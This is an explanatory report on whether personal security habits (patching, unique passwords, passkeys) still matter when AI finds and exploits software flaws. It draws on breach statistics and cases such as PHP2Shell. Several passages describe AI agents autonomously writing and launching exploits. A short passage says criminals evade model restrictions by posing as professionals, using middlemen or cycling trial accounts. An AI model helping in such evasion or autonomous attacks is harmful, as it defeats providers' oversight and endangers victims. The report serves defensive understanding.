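# Does personal security hygiene still matter when attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws?

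## How personal accounts and devices are attacked, and what AI has changed

Security hygiene means the routine precautions people take to protect their own devices and accounts. The usual ones are installing updates, keeping passwords in a password manager, signing in with passkeys (keys held by a device or password manager, each of which works on only one site), and being wary of unexpected messages. Most of this advice dates from when breaking into an up-to-date phone or browser took rare and expensive skill. Attackers with that skill tended to use it against governments, companies and a few prominent individuals, while everyone else mostly faced attacks that took less skill and money.

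AI-scale exploit discovery is the use of AI systems to find mistakes in software and build attacks on them in large numbers at low cost. It has made the ability to find and exploit these mistakes less rare. In August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with dozens of others, signed an open letter on the danger. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, they think companies and institutions have only a short time to strengthen their defences.

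Some people conclude from this that personal precautions are now futile, because a good password on a phone protects nothing if AI can break any program. Others conclude that precautions still matter, because attackers take the easiest way in, which is still an ordinary one. Google's threat researchers lean towards the second view. In a November 2026 report, they wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", giving stolen credentials and unpatched systems as examples, and that the new problem is speed and scale (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

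Attackers have four main routes to a person's data, and two of them need no software flaw. The futility argument is incomplete because it assumes that every attack is an attack on software.

### Four routes to a person's data

AI has most changed attacks that go through a person's own device. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to break in. Flaws can be in the operating system, the browser, a messaging app or the home router. Some of the worst allow remote code execution, which means an attacker elsewhere can run their own commands on the machine. The owner cannot see or repair such a flaw, but can install the vendor's repair, called a patch, once there is one.

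An attacker can also log in with stolen credentials, which doesn't require a software flaw. Attackers collect these credentials in bulk. In credential stuffing, they try passwords leaked from one service on many others, which works on people who reuse passwords. Infostealers, a type of malware, copy files, saved passwords and session cookies (the tokens that keep a browser signed in after login) from a device. Passkeys, unique passwords and a second factor (a further proof of identity besides the password) help defend against these attacks, but a stolen session cookie can bypass them because the login has already happened.

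Attackers also use deception. Phishing uses a deceptive message or site to get a person to hand over a secret or take a harmful action. Pretexting does the same through an invented situation and a relationship of trust, often by voice, as when a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department. AI systems write convincing versions of both, but these attacks still need the victim's cooperation.

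In the last route, an attacker exploits a flaw in the systems of a hospital, shop, employer or phone company to steal its records about a person. This can happen even if the person's own laptop is secure. They cannot prevent such a theft, but they can limit what it exposes, for example by never using the same password twice.

Attacks often combine software flaws with stolen passwords. For example, a shop might lose its customer database through a software flaw, and a month later someone might try the customers' passwords on their email accounts.

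### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Every software flaw starts as a mistake that nobody has noticed. A well-meaning researcher who finds one usually tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a patch, and the two then disclose the flaw publicly, normally with an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A criminal or a spy keeps the flaw secret and uses it. If attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is publicly available, it is a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking attackers, uses the same definition in its yearly counts. Once the flaw is published, it becomes a known flaw, or "n-day". It usually has a patch by then, but it remains exploitable on every device whose owner has not installed the patch.

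A device's exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and the device is still unpatched. This window differs between devices, so two people with the same model of phone can face different risks on the same day.

A case from February 2026 shows the sequence. BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff and administrators control computers remotely. An autonomous research agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in it, CVE-2026-1731, that let someone without an account run commands on the system. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Once inside, the attackers stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

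Suppose the first working exploit appeared on day four. An organisation that patched on day three would not have been exposed, while one that patched on day thirty would have been exposed for 26 days, with at least six groups of attackers active during that time. BeyondTrust's product is business software, so private individuals whose records it protected had no control over when it was patched. The sequence is the same for a phone or a browser, except that the owner is responsible for installing the patch.

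### What AI systems do at each stage

Programs that search for flaws automatically are decades old. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes, while static analysers scan its code for patterns known to be dangerous. Both are good at finding memory errors and careless handling of input, but poor at finding logic errors, where the program runs as written but doesn't do what the developer intended. Language models can infer the developer's intention from the code and spot where the code contradicts it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, singles this out as a strength of frontier models (the most capable at any given time), but adds that they still struggled with the complex permission systems of large companies.

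A suspected flaw is often unusable, because the faulty line can't be reached or another safeguard catches the error. Testing whether a flaw can be exploited used to take experts a lot of time. AI agents, which are models that can run tools and act on the results, do it by trying exploits in a practice environment. The same Google report describes APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether trial exploits for them worked. Google judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. However, Markovic reports that by November Google was describing a flood of AI-generated exploits that do not do what their makers claim.

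The attacker then has to build a reliable exploit, which means getting from a program that misbehaves to one that does what the attacker wants. This can take many steps, and AI models now do this too, often from start to finish.

Attackers can also use patches to find flaws instead of discovering them independently. A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the mistake was. Skilled people have long done this by hand, but models do it faster and can repeat it for every patch. According to Greig, Google's researchers think attackers may find this easier than discovering new zero-days. People who are slow to update are at risk because attackers can use the patch to work out where to look on their devices.

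### How capable the models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI model tries to break into without help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. On December 1, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no way in, so the models had to find routes that nobody had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt.

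These results have two limits for private individuals. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public versions would not behave the same way. A range is also a company network, so the results provide little direct evidence about attacks on an updated phone, though a model that good at finding unplanned routes through one kind of system would probably not be helpless against the other.

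Developers try to keep the full capability away from the general public. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply and pass verification to get Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Fable 5, released in June as part of the first pair, passed queries on certain topics to a weaker model. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions states that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. This is defensible because programmers need to check their own code, but it means that anyone can use the model to find flaws, which is the first stage of exploiting them.

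Safeguards like these work only while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so anyone with enough hardware can run and retrain it without being monitored. It therefore matters a lot how far open-weight models lag behind the models that developers keep on their own computers.

In July 2026 the lag looked reassuringly large. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the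 top American models.

Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Kimi technical blog describes it as the same base model with much more training, and promises the full weights by November 4. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still more than double the older K3's 33%. Moonshot's figure for K3 is close to the official 32.2%, which suggests the same test or a similar one. If so, a model that people can download in late 2026 does better than the American average of that summer.

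The lag is somewhat longer on broader measurements. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two other recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By any of these figures, capabilities that a company restricts to vetted customers this winter are likely to be available without restriction by next autumn at the latest.

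### What attackers have done with them

Test results show what researchers can get a model to do. Evidence about actual attacks is scarcer and more mixed, and most of it comes from companies that see only some of the attacks.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use it for mass exploitation, and Google thinks its discovery of the plan may have stopped them. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computer systems. It worked because the developer had written an exception to the two-factor check that trusted something it should not have, which is the kind of mistake that fuzzers miss.

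Google's evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial but fairly good. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations that a criminal has no reason to write, was laid out as neatly as a textbook example, and cited a severity score that did not exist. Google has high confidence that AI was involved but does not think the model was its own Gemini. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told the news site CyberScoop that the case is "probably the tip of the iceberg".

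The exploit got past the second factor, but it only worked for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. The most advanced AI-built attack then on record still began with a stolen login, which counts against the argument that personal security hygiene is futile.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's next large study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, counts the flaws disclosed and exploited from January to August. Disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attacks also rose. The monthly averages below come from Mascellino's account of the study, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The row for known flaws is the difference between the other two rows.

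| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws | 2.5 | 7 |

Known flaws account for well over half of the increase. Zero-days grew more slowly over the whole period, although they jumped to 22 in August, and one month is too little to tell whether that rise will last. Greig puts the total at 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 67,000 newly published flaws by late September. Even if Google misses most exploitation, attackers use a tiny fraction of the available flaws.

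Google found that 50% of the flaws it judged likely AI-discovered allowed remote code execution, against 26% of the rest. It rated 58% of the likely AI-discovered flaws as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the others, which were mostly low-risk. These figures leave about 3% of each group rated above medium. Mascellino reports that Google attributes the differences largely to researchers aiming their agents at important systems and so finding important flaws.

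The security firm VulnCheck examined whether attackers favour AI-discovered flaws. In the first half of 2026, these flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited than others, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. The two findings are compatible, because a flaw can be severe and still go unused. Google calls the confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

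By November, Google had found an attacker's unprotected server containing data stolen from victims and a system named exploit_agent. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then drafts an exploit and runs it, all without human intervention. Google had not seen that before. The FBI also issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool meant for authorised security testing, which attackers had been using against banks, government offices and healthcare organisations since at least August. According to Markovic, Google considers such tools fast but noisy, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects them to become harder to detect.

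Nearly all of these targets are organisations, but PROMPTSPY, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May, targets Android phones. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, receives instructions on where to tap and swipe, and carries them out. It can also record the owner's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it. The AI operates the phone once the malware is on it, but does not help the malware get there. Google found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store, and Android's built-in scanner blocks the known versions.

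Attackers seem to use whatever models they can get. The exploit_agent server was connected to several frontier models and to models running locally. Some attackers get commercial models to help by posing as security professionals. Others buy access through middlemen who hide the customer's identity, or run scripts that open new trial accounts as fast as the provider closes the old ones. Restricting the best models makes them harder to use and gives providers a chance to notice misuse, but it has not kept determined criminals out.

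### The same tools in defenders' hands

Vendors can use the same models to examine their own code, starting before anyone else sees it. Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a group of defenders and infrastructure companies access to Mythos, and Microsoft has its own system, MDASH.

The effects have reached software that people use every day. Mozilla ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the Firefox browser. Disclosures of flaws in Chrome rose by 563%, and VulnCheck suspects that AI tools caused the increase, though it has not confirmed which ones. The increase probably reflects very thorough inspection rather than a decline in Chrome's security, since a vendor that finds and publishes its own flaws generally publishes the fixes with them. Thorough inspection presumably also explains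 part of the doubling in total disclosures.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects this to end well. Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security products, argues that AI checks will become part of how companies write software and that code will then be harder to exploit than it has ever been, after a "critical window of risk" while the old code is still in use. How long that lasts depends on more than how fast vendors can write patches. The old code is on people's phones, laptops and routers, and it stays there until somebody replaces it. Some of those devices no longer get patches at all.

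## Which breaches a person's own precautions can prevent

Records of past attacks are the best guide to what a person's own precautions can prevent. Investigators try to work out each attack's initial access vector, the way the attacker first got in, such as an exploited flaw or a stolen password. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the best-known collection of these findings, found that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in.

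The study doesn't show that personal precautions are futile, because its victims are organisations, many of which had left known flaws unfixed for weeks. A good password at home can't protect a company's servers, but individuals mostly report losing money in other ways.

### How to read the breach figures

Verizon combines anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers attacks between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025. It draws on more than 31,000 incidents. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. An attack that only knocks a website offline is an incident but not a breach.

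The table gives the main figures as shares of breaches. Credential abuse means logging in with someone else's password or other secret. The four rows on how attackers first got in exclude breaches that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their access.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| First way in: exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |
| First way in: phishing | 16% | 16% |
| First way in: credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
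| First way in: pretexting | not listed | 6% |
| Human element at any stage | 60% | 62% |
| Third party involved | 30% | 48% |

Adding these figures up would mean little, because one breach can have several labels. Suppose a caller poses as a new employee, talks a company's help desk into resetting a password, then logs in to a cloud service and copies the company's customer records. The first way in was pretexting, but the breach also involved a human element, a third party and, later, credential abuse. Verizon gives the example of five breaches that each involved phishing, a keylogger (malware that records typing) and stolen passwords. Each method counts as 100%, so the three add up to 300%.

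The human element covers people's unintentional contributions to a breach, such as clicking on a malicious link. Those people are usually the organisation's own staff, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how many breaches more careful customers could have prevented. A careful hospital receptionist may well protect patients' records, but the patients have no influence over what the receptionist clicks on.

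The third-party figure includes attacks on a supplier that stores an organisation's data and attacks that reach the organisation through a supplier's connection to its network. It also includes attacks on a flaw in a product that the organisation bought and ran itself, so most of the breaches that began with an exploited flaw also count as third-party breaches.

None of these percentages is a probability of attack. In an appendix to the study, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading them that way, with ransomware (malware that locks up files until the victim pays) as his example. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but that does not mean an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit. The data leave out attacks that failed or went unnoticed.

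Verizon's data also leave out attacks on individuals, unless the attack harmed an organisation as well. Verizon's example of an excluded case is someone's laptop catching ransomware from a game cheat. Individuals appear in the data mainly when attackers steal information about them from organisations. Attackers took personal data such as names, addresses and phone numbers in 23% of breaches, more sensitive details such as Social Security numbers in 1.7%, and credentials in 28%.

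### What the rise in exploited flaws shows

These figures stop in October 2025, so they cannot show how far large-scale exploit discovery with AI has weakened personal precautions. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted research, and attributes the rise to slow patching. AI did not produce the 31%, but that figure is no reassurance about 2026, when both discovery and exploitation have sped up.

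Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. This year it added pretexting to its list of ways attackers first get in. A case in which a caller talks somebody into giving up a password could fit either category, so the new one took cases from credential abuse. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been at 16%, so the change accounts for three of the nine points by which it fell. The contributors of data also vary from year to year, and this time the analysts collected many more cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns. That may have shifted the mix further, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

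Looking only at how attackers first get in also understates the importance of passwords. Attackers who get in through a flaw often go on to use stolen credentials to reach the data they want. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, a larger share than for any single method of initial entry, including exploiting flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* highlights a finding from the same data that 83% of privilege escalation cases, in which an intruder already inside gains wider powers, did not involve exploiting a flaw to gain those powers.

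The patching figures matter most to the argument that precautions are futile, because they show whether attackers were breaching up-to-date systems or neglected ones. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon checked more than 13,000 organisations against the list and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They had partly fixed another 58% and left 16% unfixed. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32.

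The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before. The analysts also used one contributor's records to follow individual cases of a flaw on a system. There were 527 million cases in 2025, almost eight times as many as in the 2022 data, and 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. In every year studied, organisations closed no more than about 40% of cases in the first week, however good they were at patching. The analysts suspect this is close to a natural limit for large organisations.

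Many of the flaws that attackers use are also old. Verizon examined 991 listed flaws that somebody had tried to exploit in the previous twelve months. Attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them on 96% of days on average. Four-fifths of that group had entered the public catalogue before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to install the patch. An updated system is immune to attacks on these flaws, whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit.

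This applies only loosely to private individuals. Companies run mail servers, firewalls and remote-access systems that have to accept connections from the whole internet, so attackers can probe them directly. Phones and laptops are less exposed. In Verizon's data, user devices of all kinds were among the targets in only 5% of breaches. Individuals can also update more easily, because they have only a handful of devices and do not need to test whether a patch will break a payroll system. Someone who lets a phone update itself overnight can easily patch faster than the median company, which takes 43 days.

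The study also has some early evidence on AI and deception. Anthropic gave the analysts data on 793 attackers it had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods these attackers wanted help with, and exploiting flaws made up 32%. Yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. The analysts think AI may have helped unskilled criminals write decent English without making them more successful against companies. They add that criminals may have become more successful at defrauding individuals, which the study's data could not show.

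### What individuals report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public and businesses. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), reported losses were $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that investment fraud made up almost half of the fraud losses. Typically, the criminal in such a fraud doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the victim sends the money.

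The categories that passwords, passkeys and second factors address most directly are much smaller. *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (Security Boulevard, 2026) gives losses of $359.7 million for account takeover, in which a criminal gets control of somebody's account. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) gives $215 million for phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) and $185 million for identity theft. Even if no loss is counted twice, these add up to less than 4% of the total.

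More than 4% of the harm may be preventable, because the categories reflect how a victim or an official described the crime. If a phishing message leads to a fake investment, the loss may well appear under investment fraud. Investment fraud also ranks above phishing in dollars lost but below it in complaints. People filed 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, more than about anything else, and 72,984 about investment scams. The average loss was about $1,100 for phishing and well over $100,000 for investment fraud. A typical person is therefore much more likely to encounter phishing, though a few people lose their savings to investment fraud.

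Phishing complaints have also been falling since 2023, when there were nearly 300,000, while AI has made convincing messages easy to write. This decline is weak evidence that people are safer. Filters may be catching more messages, or people may have stopped reporting the ones they see every day. Victims may also not report the most convincing messages because they never recognise them as phishing.

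The FBI's latest report has a section on AI for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the AI figures as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. These figures are probably too low, because victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message or cloned the voice. All the FBI's figures are also incomplete because many victims never report fraud. AARP, an American organisation for older people, thinks reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion, more than any other age group.

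The US Federal Trade Commission found much the same pattern in its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024*. Consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including $5.7 billion to investment scams and nearly $3 billion to impostors.

Loss figures like these rarely show how the criminal got the password, and the best evidence on that is older. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li, Zand and colleagues, 2017) traced how criminals obtained credentials and how often those credentials opened their owners' Google accounts. Between March 2016 and March 2017, the researchers, several of whom worked at Google, found 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches, 12.4 million potential victims of phishing and 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers.

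Leaks were by far the largest source, but leaked passwords were the least likely to work. About 7% of the people in the leaks had their current Google password exposed, compared with 12% of keylogger victims and 25% of phishing victims. People in the leaks were roughly ten times as likely as a random Google user to have their account hijacked, keylogger victims about forty times as likely, and phishing victims more than four hundred times as likely.

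This is because a leaked password belongs to some other site and opens a Google account only if the owner reused it there, whereas a phishing page can capture the Google password itself. The figures are nearly ten years old and predate passkeys and the current trade in stolen session cookies. Still, none of these three methods required a new software flaw, and the account's owner could take precautions against each.

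### PHP2Shell, a flaw that users could not patch

The opposite kind of case arose in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, the name security firms gave to two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers and generates the pages visitors see. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), it runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known, including Wikipedia and many blogs and shops. One of the flaws corrupted the server's memory, which could let attackers run their own code. The other left user data on the system when PHP should have removed it.

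People had known about one of the flaws for two years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the flaw's history to a 2024 security audit, PHP's first by outsiders in several years. The volunteers and staff who handle PHP's security could not agree on a repair, since every option risked breaking existing websites, slowing them down or forcing changes on the many outside developers who write extensions. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server either, so the work kept stalling.

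The security firm Calif used AI tools to help build working exploits, and reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language, on August 11, 2026. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Attackers could now use a known weakness that had seemed harmless to break into most of the web, and the foundation made the repair its top priority.

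The foundation then arranged an embargo, under which large hosting companies and software distributors received the patch in secret so that they could install or package it before the public announcement. The embargo held for about two months, until the last few days, when rumours spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Early on October 21, according to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard released its patched version ahead of everyone else, which let attackers study the patch before most users had it. The foundation had already brought its own release forward by a day, and published the patches that Wednesday.

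Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon saw the first attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches, so PHP2Shell was a zero-day during that time. Whittaker (2026) suggests in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before any attacker did. The October attempts are consistent with this, since Calif's report came more than two months earlier, but they show that even a well-run embargo leaves some time in which nobody outside it can defend themselves.

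Accounts of the following days seem to disagree about whether a mass attack took place. Arghire describes mass activity shortly after the release, and Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports evidence of large-scale exploitation. But SC Media UK used the title *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the initial wave of mass hacks he had expected did not come.

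The most likely explanation is that few of the many attempted attacks succeeded. *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a huge rise in attempts but only limited success. The flaws were hard to exploit, and the biggest hosts already had the patch. Companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline while they updated them, which the FBI had advised for anyone who could not patch immediately.

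*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that China-linked attackers had compromised 24 firewalls by October 28, with targets in four countries, and had broken into a network linked to the US government. These attacks look more like espionage against chosen targets than theft from ordinary shops and blogs.

More may follow, because so much old PHP is still running. The scanning service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. Patches exist only for version 8.2 and later. Greig reports that Cisco's security researchers estimated about half of all vulnerable systems might never get one.

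Ordinary users of these websites could do almost nothing to protect themselves in October. Visitors usually cannot tell whether a shop runs PHP, let alone which version, and they cannot patch it. A strong password would not have helped against an attacker who controlled the server, who could read the customer records directly and may have been able to capture passwords as people typed them. Keeping their own laptops fully updated would not have helped either.

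Scribner reports that experts advised the public to secure their passwords, use a password manager and avoid panic. This advice is reasonable, but timing matters. A person who changes a password on a site that is still unpatched may be giving the new one to the attacker. It is better to start with any other account that shares the old password, and to change the password on the affected site once it has been patched.

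Customers can limit the harm from a shop's breach by taking precautions before it happens. In a hypothetical case, two customers of the same small shop lose their records to PHP2Shell. One uses the same password for email, and saved a payment card and home address with the shop years ago. The attacker can try that password on the email account and, if it works, reset the passwords of other accounts. The other customer has a password that works nowhere else and checked out as a guest without saving the card. The attacker still gets this customer's name, address and order history, but cannot use the password on other accounts.

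A passkey would have protected the login even better, because the website stores only a public key, which nobody can use to sign in. It would not have protected the order history. People also can't withhold everything in advance, because a tax office or hospital needs real names and records, and they often have no choice about dealing with it. The only protection for that information is the organisation's own security, including how quickly it patches its software and how long it keeps old data.

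### Who can stop each kind of attack

The table below sorts the main attack routes by who can act against them. "Device maker" includes the companies that write the operating system and the browser, and "service" means any organisation that holds a person's account or records. More than one party can defend against most routes, but in the last two rows the person can only reduce the damage.

| Attack route | The person | The device maker | The service |
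|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw on a phone, laptop or router | Can stop it by installing the patch or replacing a device that no longer gets patches | Has to write the patch and deliver it quickly | Can do little |
| Zero-day on a phone or laptop | Can reduce the exposure but rarely stop the attack | Can find the flaw first and add safeguards that make exploits harder | Can do little |
| Password leaked from another site | Can stop it with a unique password or a passkey | Can build in a password manager | Can offer passkeys and block suspicious logins |
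| Phishing for a password | Can stop it with a passkey, or by not typing the password | Can warn about known phishing sites | Can offer passkeys and stop accepting passwords |
| Infostealer that copies session cookies | Can often stop it by not running unknown software | Can block malware and make cookies harder to copy | Can end sessions early and ask for a new login |
| Call or message that talks the victim into paying | Can stop it by checking through another channel | Can flag suspicious calls and messages | A bank can delay or query an unusual payment |
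| Caller who deceives a service's own staff | Can only limit what the service holds | Can do little | Can stop it with strict identity checks at the help desk |
| Flaw in a service's systems, as in PHP2Shell | Can only limit what the service holds and avoid reusing its password | Can do little | Can stop it by patching, or by going offline until it has patched |

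## Installing updates, and protecting devices before a patch exists

A patch stops attacks on a known flaw, but only once the device is running it. AI has cut the time attackers need to build an exploit, so updating only every few weeks is riskier than it used to be. Some attacks begin before a patch exists, and prompt updating can't help against those until one is released.

### How much prompt updating helps

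For each flaw on a device, the exposure window starts when a working exploit appears and ends when the update is installed. If the update is installed first, there is no exposure window.

Suppose attackers learn to exploit 20 flaws a year in a phone's software. If each exploit appears 30 days after the patch, an owner who updates on day 14 has no exposure and would gain nothing by updating sooner. If each exploit appears after one day, the same owner is exposed to each flaw for 13 days, or 260 flaw-days a year. An owner who updates on day 2 is exposed to each flaw for one day, or 20 flaw-days a year.

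The table adds a case in which exploits appear a week before the patch. All the figures are illustrative flaw-days per year.

| When the exploit appears | Updating on day 14 | Updating on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day after the patch | 260 | 20 |
| 7 days before the patch | 420 | 180 |

Updating on day 2 instead of day 14 avoids no exposure when exploits are slow to appear, but it avoids 240 flaw-days when they appear a day after the patch. It avoids the same 240 when exploits appear a week before the patch, but someone who updates on day 2 is still exposed for 180 flaw-days, 140 of them before the patch exists. Only the vendor can shorten the exposure before the patch, by finding the flaw sooner or writing the patch faster.

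The calculation treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. Someone with a secret exploit tends to save it for valuable targets, because each use risks discovery. Once a patch is released, many more attackers can use it to find the flaw and build an exploit, and they have little reason to hold back. For most people, the weeks after a patch are therefore likely to be more dangerous than the weeks before it, and they can reduce that later risk by installing the update promptly.

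### How quickly exploits appear

The most widely quoted figure for how quickly attackers exploit flaws comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins at companies. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The negative averages mean that exploitation typically began before the patch came out.

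Updating can still be useful even though the average attack starts a week before the patch. That average covers only flaws with confirmed exploitation, and it mixes zero-days with flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch. In the 2023 data, 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. With a mix like that, the average depends more on the share of zero-days than on how fast attackers exploit patched flaws. A single zero-day that spies used quietly for a year can also shift the average more than two dozen ordinary flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) discusses the −7-day average in connection with espionage through corporate routers and remote-access equipment, not phones or home computers.

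Attackers first exploited the other 41 flaws from 2023 after a patch was available, so these flaws are more useful to someone deciding when to update. According to CPO Magazine, attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Someone who updated within a day would have been ahead of the first known attack on 88% of them, compared with only 44% for someone who took a month. Attackers exploited nearly all of them within six months, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The sample is small. It also predates AI agents that can build exploits, so the early shares are presumably higher now.

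VulnCheck instead measures the time from a flaw's entry in the public catalogue to the first evidence of exploitation. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier for 23% of the flaws, down from 29%.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also groups the 495 flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared. For 75 of them, it appeared between one and 31 days after publication, for 156 between 32 days and a year, and for 148 after more than a year. So about six in ten had no reported attack until at least a month after publication.

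These figures probably make attackers look slower than they are. Evidence of an attack can surface long after it began, and each old flaw attacked for the first time raises the median. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many blogs and shops, which private individuals rarely run.

The two companies' figures are therefore compatible. Mandiant's average is heavily weighted towards skilled attackers with zero-days, while VulnCheck's median includes many old flaws. The mean and median can differ widely when data is this uneven. For example, the security firm Tenable found that working exploit code appeared an average of about 21 days after a flaw's publication, but the median was three days.

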